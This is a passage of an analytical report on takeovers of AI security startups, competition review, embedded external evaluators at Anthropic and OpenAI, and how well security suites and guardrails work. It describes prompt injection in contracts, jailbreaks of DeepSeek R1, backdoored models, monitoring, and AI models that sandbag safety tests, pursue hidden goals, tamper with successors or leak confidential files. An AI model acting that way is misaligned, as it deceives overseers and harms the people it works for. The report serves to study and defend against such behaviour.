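CrowdStrike expects to complete the Zscaler deal between August 2027 and January 2028. Until then the two companies must operate separately, so SPLX's staff could spend more than a year not knowing whether their product will be continued.

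### Startups that remain independent

Most AI security products still have independent owners, including 74 of the 102 in the Agent Security Index. That count predates the Zenity deal and weights every product equally, regardless of how many customers it has. The acquired products probably protect far more companies than their share of the list suggests.

Investors are still funding new startups, such as AIR Security. The early-stage rounds Jonathan Care cited average nearly $19 million, enough to pay a small team for several years.

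The takeovers may be attracting some of this money. The investors who bought into Zenity in August at $500 million will have made about 40 percent in four months, if the figure for F5's price is right. Vertex, an early investor, stands to gain 20 to 30 times its initial investment, according to Globes. CalypsoAI sold for more than four times the total it had raised, according to SiliconANGLE's *F5 acquires AI security provider CalypsoAI for $180M* (2025). Returns like these encourage investors to fund more startups, mainly ones that a large vendor might want to buy.

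### How regulators treated these deals

Most purchases of AI security startups are too small to get much attention from competition authorities. The European Union's merger rules normally require at least two of the companies in a deal to each have European sales above €100 million. Zenity's worldwide sales are probably less than half that. In the United States, companies generally had to report takeovers worth more than $126.4 million in 2025 and $133.9 million in 2026. The estimated prices of Apex Security and Dreadnode fall below those limits.

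In March 2025, Google agreed to buy Wiz for $32 billion in cash, a deal large enough for a full antitrust review. Wiz scans companies' cloud accounts for weaknesses, including those in AI systems, and works with Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds as well as Google's. Competitors could fear that Google would make Wiz work best on its own cloud, or use it to learn about the customers of other clouds.

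The US Department of Justice let Google's purchase of Wiz proceed in November 2025, and the European Commission approved it without conditions in February 2026. The Commission reasoned that Google was well behind Amazon and Microsoft in cloud services, and that customers could move to other security vendors if Google bundled Wiz or stopped it from working properly elsewhere. It also found that the data Google would gain was not commercially sensitive and was generally available to other security companies. Google completed the purchase in March 2026.

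The decision was reasonable on competition grounds. Google has promised to keep Wiz available on other clouds, and it has a strong commercial reason to do so because many of Wiz's customers use them. But the promise is voluntary, unlike Intel's commitments on McAfee. The main difference between the two cases is that Google, third in cloud services, had far less market power than Intel.

### Microsoft and bundling in the United Kingdom

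Merger reviews don't cover cases where a company builds its own security tool and adds it to a suite. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can act in these cases under a 2024 law that lets it give a company "strategic market status", but only if the company has substantial and entrenched power in a digital market. The CMA can then set rules for how the company behaves without finding that it broke the law.

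On October 16, 2026, the CMA proposed giving Microsoft this status for its business software (CMA, *Business software and cloud services*, 2026). The final decision is due by February 13, 2027 (CMA, *Microsoft's business software ecosystem*, 2026).

The case explicitly covers security software. When the investigation began in May, the CMA's *Investigation Notice* listed Defender, Entra (which manages users' identities and access) and Intune (which manages their devices) alongside Windows, Office and Microsoft's database software. The CMA said it would consider whether bundling, limits on interoperability or default settings make it harder for customers to switch. Symantec and Kaspersky complained about much the same methods years earlier, but the new case covers software for businesses and public bodies, so Kaspersky's home users would not benefit directly.

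The notice also covers Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, when people use it inside programs such as Word and Outlook or through the Microsoft 365 Copilot app. In May, it was still unclear how far the case would cover Microsoft's other AI products, according to *Getting down to business*, a summary by the law firm Macfarlanes. The case's scope matters to AI security startups because Microsoft can sell a company AI agents, the identity system that gives those agents permissions and the product that monitors them. A startup that wants to protect the same agents needs Microsoft's cooperation.

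The Coalition for Fair Software Licensing, which campaigns against Microsoft's licence terms, wants the CMA to make Microsoft separate parts of its suites. That could help specialists compete on quality, but small firms that lost a free tool and bought no replacement could end up worse off. An interoperability rule would avoid this problem, because customers could keep Defender and specialists could still get the data they need to catch what Defender misses.

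The CMA is looking at a related problem in cloud services. In November 2026 it asked for evidence on how cloud developers use identity and access management, the systems that decide which people and programs can use which resources. If each cloud handles permissions differently, a startup must build a separate connection to each before it can limit what an agent does.

### Common standards for agent security

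Common standards could reduce that work, but so far they cover only part of it. The best established is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024 and many of its competitors adopted. It gives agents a uniform way to find and use tools, so a security startup can write one program that inspects MCP requests from many vendors' agents.

MCP doesn't establish whether a request is safe. The maker of a tool can label it as read-only or destructive, but the protocol includes a warning that agents' developers shouldn't trust such labels unless they trust whoever supplied them. A request to delete a file also looks the same whether the user wanted it or an attacker hid the instruction in an email. To distinguish the two, a security product needs information about the agent's purpose and what the agent has read, which MCP has no reliable way to supply.

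Another standard, the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework, covers records of security events. Amazon, Splunk and other companies started it in 2022. It gives security products common names for the details of an event, so a login looks the same whichever product recorded it. CrowdStrike and Zscaler were both founding members, so a customer could in principle combine records from the two without waiting for a merger.

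It is harder to get one vendor's product to act on another's warning. Zenity's dependence on each agent platform would hardly matter if all platforms accepted the same command to stop an agent. OWASP's list of the top ten risks for agents gives vendors a shared vocabulary, but it is guidance for people and does not connect products.

Anand wrote that attackers operate in the "seams" between components. F5 and CrowdStrike propose to close those seams by owning the products on both sides. A shared standard for describing an agent's purpose, reporting suspicious actions and ordering a halt could close many of them while leaving customers free to choose their vendors. However, the large vendors would have to support the standard, and they need it less with each additional product they own.

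## Research, open tools and independent testing after the sale

A free tool can spread without the large-vendor support that a shared standard needs. Several of the acquired startups gave away software and published their attacks on AI models, partly to attract paying customers. Small firms, academics and even competitors could use this work. The buyers mainly wanted the commercial products, so they could stop supporting the free work, as happened with Bugtraq.

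Protect AI, Invariant Labs and Promptfoo released their best-known tools under open-source licences, so anyone may change the code and distribute the result, rights that PGP's users lacked. A new owner can put a stricter licence on later versions but can't take back the copies already in use. However, someone has to keep updating a copied guardrail, unlike an encryption format such as OpenPGP.

### Free tools and papers under new owners

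Cisco's takeover of Robust Intelligence was the first of these to be announced, so there has been the most time to see its effects. Before the sale, the startup's researchers had helped develop an automatic method for getting AI models to break their rules. In January 2025, five months after the announcement, some of the same researchers tested R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with 50 harmful requests. All 50 attacks succeeded, and Cisco published the result. That April, a Cisco group led by Yaron Singer, a co-founder of Robust Intelligence, released a language model for security analysts that anyone could download.

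Public work continued after the sale, and a founder stayed to lead some of it. But the free model helps analysts defend computer networks, a business Cisco was already in, and does little to protect AI systems. Counting publications would not show this change of subject.

Lakera is best known for Gandalf, a free online game in which players try to trick a chatbot into revealing a password. In October 2025, a month after Check Point announced its purchase, Lakera and Britain's AI Security Institute published a benchmark built from players' attacks on a version of the game. The benchmark lets anyone compare how well models resist attack. Lakera must have done most of the work before the sale, so Check Point deserves little credit for it. But Check Point has a good reason to keep the game running, because players supply new attacks that can improve the guardrail it sells.

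Invariant Labs wrote MCP-Scan, a free scanner that looks for malicious instructions in the descriptions of agents' tools. Snyk bought the company in June 2025, then extended the scanner to agents' add-on skills and used it to check thousands of skills from public sites. The project seems to have grown under Snyk, whose customers are software developers who can try a free scanner on their own and later persuade their employers to pay for more.

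Protect AI had three public projects when Palo Alto Networks bought it. LLM Guard is a free guardrail, ModelScan checks model files for malicious code, and huntr pays people who find flaws in open-source AI software. Protect AI had itself bought LLM Guard and huntr from smaller companies and kept them going. Palo Alto can use reports to huntr to improve a commercial scanner, which gives it a reason to pay for them. It has less reason to support ModelScan, which offers for free part of what Protect AI sold as Guardian, its paid scanner. Guardian already did more than ModelScan before the sale, so a widening gap would not by itself show that Palo Alto had changed Protect AI's plan.

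SPLX, the red-teaming startup that Zscaler bought, also released Agentic Radar, a free program that maps the agents and tools in a developer's code. If CrowdStrike completes its purchase of Zscaler, Agentic Radar will have had two new owners within about two years, each of which had to decide whether to keep funding it.

Counts of code changes can be a misleading way to compare these projects before and after a sale. A project that moves to the buyer's account can look abandoned at its old address, and automatic updates can make a neglected project look active. For a security tool, the time maintainers take to respond to a newly published attack would be a more useful measure.

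### What OpenAI bought with Promptfoo

Ian Webster and Michael D'Angelo founded Promptfoo in 2024, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI moves to bring Promptfoo into Frontier*. Promptfoo began as an open-source program for evaluating prompts and models and later added a commercial version for security teams, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026).

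A developer gives Promptfoo a list of prompts, models and test questions, and rules for what counts as a good answer. The program runs each question on each model and shows the results side by side. It can also write attacks for a particular application. To test an airline's booking assistant, it might write a message in which a passenger who has lost her ticket asks for someone else's travel details. It then checks whether the assistant leaked anything or used a tool it shouldn't have.

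Promptfoo said a quarter of the Fortune 500 already used its tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). That use could range from one engineer with the free version to a company-wide contract. Even so, the tools were unusually popular for a company less than two years old.

OpenAI (2026) announced on March 9 that Promptfoo's technology would become part of Frontier, its platform for creating and running agents. OpenAI also promised to keep improving the open-source version. For a company that uses several developers' models, that promise matters less than it may seem, because OpenAI could add to the free version every week and still test agents on Frontier more thoroughly than agents anywhere else.

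So far the worry is mostly about trust. Promptfoo still works with models from Anthropic, Google, Mistral and many others, according to Sacra's *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition*. Sacra expects some customers to look for a neutral tester anyway, and suggests Protect AI, SPLX or Noma Security. But Protect AI and SPLX already belong to large vendors, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler respectively. Those vendors don't mainly sell AI models, so a bank choosing between OpenAI and Anthropic could reasonably trust Protect AI or SPLX more than Promptfoo. It would have less reason to trust them about their owners' security products.

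### How an owner can bias a test without cheating

Suppose Promptfoo's engineers write 100 new attacks, and an OpenAI model and a competitor's model each fail 20 of them. The engineers work for OpenAI, so their colleagues see the attacks two months before Promptfoo releases them and fix 15 of the failures. After the release, customers see OpenAI's model fail 5 percent of the tests and the competitor's model fail 20 percent.

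Every number in that comparison is correct, but OpenAI's model is safer only if the fixes also work against attacks nobody has written yet. If they work only against those 100 attacks, the two models are equally weak and the test's users have been misled. McAfee's competitors feared something similar when Intel bought McAfee, because McAfee might have learned about new processors before they did. OpenAI could remove most of this advantage by giving every developer the new attacks on the same day.

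A company that tests an application has to describe what the application does and where it is weak. If OpenAI's servers process any of this information, a customer testing an Anthropic model could be giving OpenAI information about a competitor's weaknesses that it could advertise. A customer that knows about this risk can avoid it by running the open-source program on its own computers with a grading model from another provider.

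The best argument for the takeover is that a tester inside the company sees more and can get faults fixed. An outsider usually sends a model requests and reads the replies, while OpenAI's own staff can study how the model was trained, look at unreleased versions and ask the responsible engineer why an agent ignored its instructions. When an independent Promptfoo found that a bank's assistant obeyed hidden instructions, the bank could add a guardrail, but every other company using the same model had to find and fix the problem separately. OpenAI may be able to fix the model once for all of them.

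That is a large benefit, and it could easily outweigh the bias for a company that has already chosen OpenAI, but it doesn't help a company that is still deciding. Every software maker needs testers on its own staff, and nobody expects them to be neutral. OpenAI could have hired such people without taking over a tool that its competitors' customers also relied on. Anyone can still use the open-source code to set up a neutral version, but they will have to pay for new attacks.

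### Anthropic and Opaque Systems

On October 13, 2026, Anthropic announced a deal to buy Opaque Systems, whose team would join Anthropic to strengthen security controls across its models, according to Coker (2026) in *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup*.

Opaque sells confidential computing. Companies usually encrypt data stored on a disk or crossing a network, but a computer has to decrypt it to work with it. At that point, an intruder or a cloud provider's administrator might read it. Confidential computing keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected part of the processor. The processor can also sign a statement identifying the program running there. A hospital could check that statement before sending patient records to an AI model, and refuse to send them if someone had changed the program.

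Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems* that companies were already using Opaque's technology with real AI systems. Opaque's customers in May included Anthropic, ServiceNow, Accenture and Encore Capital, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Anthropic plans to use the technology to protect the work of agents, and LeMagIT's *IA et informatique confidentielle* (2026) suggests that the company might add homomorphic encryption, a way of computing with data without decrypting them.

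Opaque is closing down, according to a Japanese article by 三村 (2026), *Anthropic、機密AI企業Opaque Systemsの技術・人材を獲得*. Anthropic's deal therefore looks more like an acquihire than F5's purchase of Zenity, whose product F5 plans to keep selling. People who use Anthropic's models may get better protection for their data. Opaque's other customers may have to find a new supplier, and those who want to use its technology with another developer's models can no longer buy it from Opaque.

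Some of Opaque's work may outlast the company. Seven weeks before the sale, OPAQUE (2026) announced TRACE, an open standard for evidence about what an AI system does while it runs. Its partners included the chip makers AMD and Intel. OpenPGP also began shortly before a sale, and it lasted because other programmers wrote software for it. 三村 mentions that Opaque's open-source work will continue, but TRACE will probably need the chip makers to stay interested.

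Opaque's technology also creates less of a conflict of interest than Promptfoo's. Red teaming involves many judgements about which attacks to try and what counts as a failure, and the owner can influence all of them. In confidential computing, the processor uses a key from the chip maker to sign evidence of which program is running, so a customer doesn't have to take the AI developer's word for it. Anthropic could use this technology to help outside testers by proving that the model they examined is the one its customers get.

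Two days after Anthropic announced its security purchase, Cohere, a third AI developer, said it plans to buy AISLE, which builds systems that find and repair unknown flaws in critical software. Coker reports that AISLE's three founders will take leadership roles at Cohere. They are staying, at least at first, but their new duties range from corporate security to developing Cohere's models. Cohere will decide how much of their time goes into finding flaws in widely used software, which threaten many people who have never heard of either company.

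### The case for testing from the inside

Outside testers can see what happens inside an AI developer without selling their company. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both began letting staff from other organisations work on their premises.

For years outsiders mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this misses some of the worst risks. Developers use new models internally long before release, and a misaligned model could use that time to tamper with its successor. Safety also depends on things that no test of the model reveals, such as whether the company monitors the model everywhere it is used. A model may also behave differently if it realises it is being tested. Apollo cites a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident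 began too early in development for a final test to catch.

Apollo's business is testing models and it wanted this kind of access, so it was arguing partly in its own interest, but its reasons are still good. They also show why earlier access was only a partial answer. *Strengthening safety with external testing* says OpenAI has let outside groups examine some models before release since GPT-4. For GPT-5, these groups looked at deception, attacks on computer systems and whether the model could plan laboratory experiments. The tests covered what the model could do, but not how OpenAI's staff supervised it.

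### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had started to receive access much like an employee's. Anthropic wants to be publicly accountable, but publishing some of the relevant information could help attackers or competitors, so it lets METR see the information and publish conclusions about the risks.

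METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports as an outside organization. For the review published as *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR's evidence included answers to more than two dozen questions and a version of the report with five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public one. That is a lot of access by ordinary standards, but the answers depended on METR knowing which questions to ask.

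Six METR employees now have laptops from Anthropic, space in its offices and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. A Ukrainian article by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, quotes the rules on publication. Anthropic can't veto a report, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

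METR's right to comment on redactions makes it riskier for Anthropic to misuse them. Suppose METR found that a monitoring system missed half of the dangerous actions in a test, and Anthropic removed the figure on the grounds that it revealed a model's design. METR could still tell readers that it considered the redaction unjustified, which might harm Anthropic more than the figure itself.

Anthropic also works with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture.

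### Four pilots at OpenAI

OpenAI's arrangement is more restricted. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced agreements with METR and three other organisations on November 16, each for a defined piece of work.

Apollo Research will place six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. They will examine whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice it. OpenAI sets rules for what Apollo can see, but Apollo may publicly describe the limits it worked under.

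Transluce has six weeks on site. It will review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score in training without doing the task properly), according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. This could be particularly useful because a company that relies on poor tests may sincerely believe its model is safe. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside AI models, is the fourth partner.

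| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI | Promptfoo's team at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Anthropic grants roughly what its own risk teams have | OpenAI and each assessor agree on a limited scope | OpenAI decides, as the employer |
| Redaction | Anthropic, in narrow categories; METR may criticise it publicly | OpenAI, for confidential information | OpenAI |
| Publication | METR decides | Each assessor decides, but OpenAI can ask for a delay | OpenAI decides |

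OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise, though it may have met its looser commitment to outside evaluation under a White House agreement. He still welcomes the pilots because the partners are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to invite them.

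If Transluce notices something worrying in a part of the company that its agreement doesn't cover, it may have no right to look further. An assessor that hopes a short pilot will lead to a longer one also has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. But a narrow question with a deadline is more likely to produce a clear answer than an open-ended review.

### How independent the embedded testers are

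Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that even employee-like access won't make METR a real check. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people for the job, and Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes.

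Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic announced the terms. The ban on vetoes answers only part of the criticism. Anthropic can't simply suppress a report it dislikes, but it could decline to continue the arrangement if METR published something very damaging, and METR could do nothing except tell people. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

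That is still more than most employees could do. A researcher at Promptfoo who thought OpenAI was hiding a serious flaw would risk her job by publishing it, as Dan Geer found at @stake. If METR's staff published such a finding about Anthropic, they would lose access to the company but keep their jobs. METR also shouldn't need Anthropic's goodwill to survive, since it reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

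Giving outside evaluators access to a developer's secrets also creates security risks. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to access public AI models, and they later probed its systems, though METR believes they got no sensitive information. An evaluator that kept a developer's secrets on its own computers would be a more attractive target than METR was then. Developers therefore have a legitimate reason to insist that evaluators use company laptops or a secure room, even though this also lets the developers see what the evaluators are doing.

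Good tests require more than access. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter too. Outsiders can rerun Promptfoo's open-source tests and dispute the results, but they have to trust METR about what it observed on Anthropic's internal systems because they can't repeat the observation. Anthropic has been in early discussions with Hugging Face about working together.

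Ownership could also change. METR is a nonprofit with no shares for a developer to buy, although a developer could hire its staff. OpenAI's rules for its assessors include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, which should make such moves harder to hide or rush. Goodfire is a startup with investors, and an AI developer could buy it as OpenAI bought Promptfoo. Anthropic's criteria bar an evaluator from holding shares in the company it evaluates, but a takeover would create the same conflict because the developer would own its evaluator.

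## Which AI safety problems the suites cover and which they leave out

METR and Apollo Research examine the models of a few AI developers. Most companies that use those models will rely on a security suite, so the suites largely determine which AI safety problems get everyday attention. By late 2026, five large vendors had broad AI security suites: Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Check Point. All but Microsoft had built part of their suite by buying startups listed in the earlier table of deals.

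### What five suites offer

The table below compares the suites on the seven problems from the first section. It relies on the vendors' own descriptions, mainly Microsoft's guide to Defender, Palo Alto Networks' *Prisma AIRS*, CrowdStrike's *AI Detection and Response*, Cisco's data sheet for AI Defense and Check Point's *AI Security Solutions*. "Not listed" means no such feature appears in these descriptions, though the vendor may have one. "Preview" means customers can try a feature before the vendor considers it finished.

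| Problem | Microsoft | Palo Alto Networks | CrowdStrike | Cisco | Check Point | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Detects and blocks it (partly preview) | Blocks it and tests for it | Blocks it | Blocks it and tests for it | Filters what goes into applications | Mixed, mostly for free guardrails |
| Leakage of confidential data | Detects and blocks data theft | Blocks leaks | Blocks or redacts data | Blocks leaks | Filters what comes out of applications | Little |
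| Agents with too many permissions | Finds risky permissions (preview) | Finds agents and their risks | Limits access to the length of a task | Allows or blocks tools | Controls tool calls and file access | Little |
| Backdoors hidden in models | Scans models for malicious code | Scans for backdoors and poisoned data | Blocks malicious software packages | Scans models and training data | Not listed | None apparent |
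| Harm from many interacting agents | Records which agents an agent calls | Tests multi-agent systems | Limits what agents can reach together | Not listed | Not listed | None apparent |
| Misuse for mass harm | Not listed | Tests for unsafe answers | Not listed | Filters harmful content | Not listed | Tests of AI developers' own safeguards |
| Models that pursue unintended goals | Blocks some unsafe actions (preview) | Agent gateway (limited preview) | Blocks some unsafe actions | Blocks some unsafe actions | Controls agents' actions | None apparent |

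The first four rows are nearly full, and they cover the problems that cost customers the most. The last three have fewer entries, and the features they do list mostly protect the customer rather than outsiders.

The suites have made good progress on permissions. Microsoft (2026) is giving agents from other companies' platforms, including Amazon's, Google's and Salesforce's, an identity in its own system, so an administrator can review what each agent may do and revoke its access from one place. This improves interoperability, which security vendors have accused Microsoft of obstructing since 2006. But it also makes customers depend on Microsoft's identity system to control agents that Microsoft didn't build.

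Some features protect fewer people than the table suggests. In mid-2026, Microsoft's tool for blocking prompt injection on employees' computers was still a preview and worked with only two agents, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI. Microsoft advises customers to start in audit mode, which is a sensible way to check for false alarms, but in that mode Defender records attacks without stopping them. Cisco sells AI Defense in three editions, and the Runtime Essentials edition doesn't include red teaming.

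The row on backdoors combines two problems. A downloaded model file can contain ordinary malicious code, which a scanner can find much as an antivirus program would. A backdoor planted during training is harder to find because it is part of what the model has learned, and the file contains no suspicious code. Microsoft lists malware and exposed passwords among the things its scanner looks for, but no learned behaviour. Cisco also scans training data for signs of tampering, but this helps only customers that have the data, and companies that download a finished model usually don't.

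Palo Alto Networks claims that its scanner looks for backdoors in a model's structure and for the effects of poisoned data, according to ADMIN Magazine's *Palo Alto Networks Launches Prisma AIRS 2.0*. No public test seems to have measured how many of these it finds.

The features for interacting agents work best inside one company. A CrowdStrike executive told SiliconANGLE that giving each agent its own identity keeps agents from jointly reaching systems they aren't authorized to use. But the purchasing agents in the first section's example belonged to a dozen companies. A suite bought by one company could not restrain the other eleven companies' agents, and each agent might have permission for everything it did.

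Misuse for mass harm is even harder to prevent from inside a customer's network. Cisco can filter dangerous advice out of a bank's chatbot, which protects the bank's reputation, but someone who wants help with a biological weapon would look for a model without the filter.

Several vendors now mention models that pursue unintended goals, and Cisco says it can block "deceptive or misaligned behaviors". The suites cover the part of this problem that would soon cost a customer money. CrowdStrike's *AIDR* (2026) describes an agent that tried to complete a data-sharing task by putting confidential company files on a public file-sharing site. A suite can catch that because it breaks a rule, but it is much less likely to catch a model that deliberately does badly in a safety test, where a weak answer violates nothing.

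The table will soon be out of date. The executive who spoke to SiliconANGLE said CrowdStrike had no kill switch for rogue agents, at least not in the form customers might expect. On its product page, CrowdStrike now offers a kill switch that cuts off access to chosen models and providers, and promises another that works by type of agent.

### How well guardrails work

Prompt injection has the most products and the most outside tests, so it best shows how far a listed feature can fall short of solving the problem. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (Heimann, Taylor and Jacob, 2026) tested eleven freely available guardrails on 683 contracts from the researchers' own company's collection and 510 public ones. A company that uses AI to review a contract is reading text written by the other side, which has a motive to plant instructions in it.

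Two of the guardrails came from Protect AI, the startup that Palo Alto Networks bought in 2025. The newer version raised false alarms on 60.61 percent of the company's contracts and 42.55 percent of the public ones. Even at the lower rate, a firm that reviews 1,000 harmless contracts a month would have to look into about 425 false alarms. The older version flagged only 0.59 and 2.35 percent, but it was hardly better than chance at detecting attacks. It scored about 0.5 at telling contracts with a planted instruction from the same contracts without one, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

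The false alarms come partly from the length of the documents. A guardrail scans a contract in pieces and flags the whole contract if any piece triggers an alarm. If a contract has 20 pieces and each has an independent 3 percent chance of causing a false alarm, the guardrail will flag about 46 percent of harmless contracts (1 − 0.97^20). A product that does well on short chatbot messages can therefore flag too many harmless contracts to be useful to a law firm.

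Palo Alto Networks did not cause this failure, because the newer version dates from 2024. The test also does not show how well Prisma AIRS works, since the paid suite may use better detectors than the free ones.

General AI models did much better than the specialised guardrails. Claude Opus 4.8, given written instructions on what to look for, flagged no harmless contracts and always scored the altered contract higher than the original. In another setup, a smaller Claude model read everything and Opus checked only what it flagged. Together they caught 90 percent of the planted instructions that guardrails are meant to detect, with no false alarms, for less than a sixth of the cost of using Opus alone.

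That result supports Jonathan Care's expectation that model providers will take over much of the work of detecting prompt injection. It also suggests that some startups' products were going to lose their value whoever owned them. But Heimann and colleagues work for a company that sells contract review, and they designed both the attacks and the instructions for Claude. A real attacker could also keep trying until an attack worked.

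Guardrails also perform differently on different kinds of text. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), one research detector missed far more attacks in computer code, while another raised more false alarms on legal text. A third flagged about 92 percent of harmless messages after the testers reformatted them. An average score would hide these failures, so a customer needs results for the kind of text it handles.

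Guardrails that block harmful content show a similar pattern. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 of them and found that some blocked a lot of safe material while others let through too much unsafe material. PolyGuard-8B, one of the better-balanced models, missed 9.58 percent of unsafe requests and blocked 9.11 percent of safe ones.

A model's words can also be a poor guide to its actions. In tests for *RAIL Guard* (2026), GPT-5.3 produced less unsafe text than GPT-5.2 (9.4 versus 17.0 percent) but took unsafe actions more often (16.8 versus 8.0 percent). Checking only the text did little to reduce unsafe actions by GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it worked well for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers were testing their own tool, which checks actions before an agent carries them out, so they had a reason to want this result. Still, the result helps explain why vendors that began by filtering text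 have moved on to checking agents' actions.

Some of the best outside evidence for large vendors comes from *ChannelGuard* (2026), which tested five models in more than 5,700 runs. GPT-5 relied heavily on the filter in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, for protection against attacks through tools and stored memories. Without a provider's filter, Qwen followed 80 percent of malicious instructions placed in users' requests, and Llama followed 77 percent. The models differ in other ways, so the filter can't explain the whole gap. But a filter that a large vendor turns on for every customer probably protects many companies that would never have bought one.

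Buyers may soon have better tests of the paid products. SecureIQLab, a testing company, began a test of AI security products in April 2026 and planned to publish it on July 20, according to AMTSO's *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026). NSS Labs, whose name has been revived six years after the original company closed, has published a method for testing guardrails and similar products. SecurityBrief UK reported that F5, Amazon's cloud business and Microsoft supported its earlier paper on the subject. Their help could make the tests more realistic, but all three sell products that NSS Labs might test.

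### Who works on the neglected problems

AI developers do most of the work to prevent people from using AI to cause mass harm, with uneven results. In July 2026, the nonprofit FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*). The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300.

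All four developers have released newer models since then, so the ranking may have changed. The more lasting finding is that some developers had not adopted effective safeguards that already existed. FAR.AI built its proposed minimum standard entirely from defences that other developers already used. A startup could hardly have closed that gap by inventing new defences, and no takeover had made the existing ones unavailable.

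Developers have also had more reason to study some safety problems than others. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found few or no papers on three subjects and did not expect the companies' incentives to study them to grow much. The subjects were safety among multiple agents, designing systems to be safe from the start, and "model organisms", which are models trained to misbehave so that researchers can study the causes.

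Counting papers can mislead because companies keep some safety research secret, so Delaney and colleagues also considered what a company would gain from studying each subject. Their forecast was too pessimistic about model organisms. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic's researchers built one by training a model to have a hidden goal, then asked several teams to find the goal. A developer can use such work to check its own models, but it gains less from studying how its agents behave among competitors' agents.

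A larger study, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), identified 1,178 safety or reliability papers among 9,439 on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. It compared the work of five AI companies with that of six American universities. The companies increasingly studied how to align and test models before release, and gave less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias. Both groups left large gaps in areas such as health care, finance and addictive features.

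Security suites don't fill that gap, although they monitor deployed AI systems every day. A suite can record that a medical chatbot leaked a patient's name, but its vendor has no reason to check whether the chatbot gives worse advice to older patients. The vendor would need to see the advice and the patients' outcomes, and its customer might not want to pay for the check. Strauss and colleagues recommend giving outside researchers more access to data on how people use AI, which would help only if somebody also paid for the research.

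There is some research on interacting agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) investigated why a team of agents can act less safely than one agent alone. On software and consulting tasks, much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored problems or left them to others. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinating agent publish a safety specification. Letting the agents talk in a group or criticise one another did not reliably help.

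A company could adopt either remedy by changing its agents' instructions, without buying a product. That helps customers but gives a startup little to sell. A large vendor could build the remedy into a suite and spread it widely at almost no cost. The remedy would not work for agents from competing companies, though, because they have no common coordinator to appoint the safety lead.

Charities and governments pay for some of the work that has no customers. The Cooperative AI Foundation started in 2021 with a $15 million commitment to fund research on how AI systems can cooperate. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) offered about $40 million for technical research on AI safety. That July, Britain's AI Security Institute and its partners announced a £15 million fund for research on alignment, or getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend. Donors recently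 committed $71 million to METR, which shows that they can now support a large evaluator.

These sums are small compared with the roughly $3.8 billion that large vendors have agreed to pay for AI security startups. Open Philanthropy's offer was about 1 percent of that. The comparison is rough, because a takeover price mostly reflects expected sales, while a grant pays directly for research. Still, a researcher who wants to study interacting agents will find far fewer employers than one who wants to build guardrails.

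### Whether takeovers caused the gaps

There is little sign that the startups worked on the neglected problems before they were sold, as some should have if takeovers had created these gaps. The startups in the earlier table of deals sold guardrails, scanners, red teaming and tools for controlling employees' AI use or agents' access. Lakera's two main products when Check Point bought it, for instance, assessed AI systems before release and protected them in use, according to SalesTechStar's *Check Point Acquires Lakera to Deliver End-to-End AI Security for Enterprises*. None of the startups seems to have had a main product for preventing mass harm or conflicts between different companies' agents.

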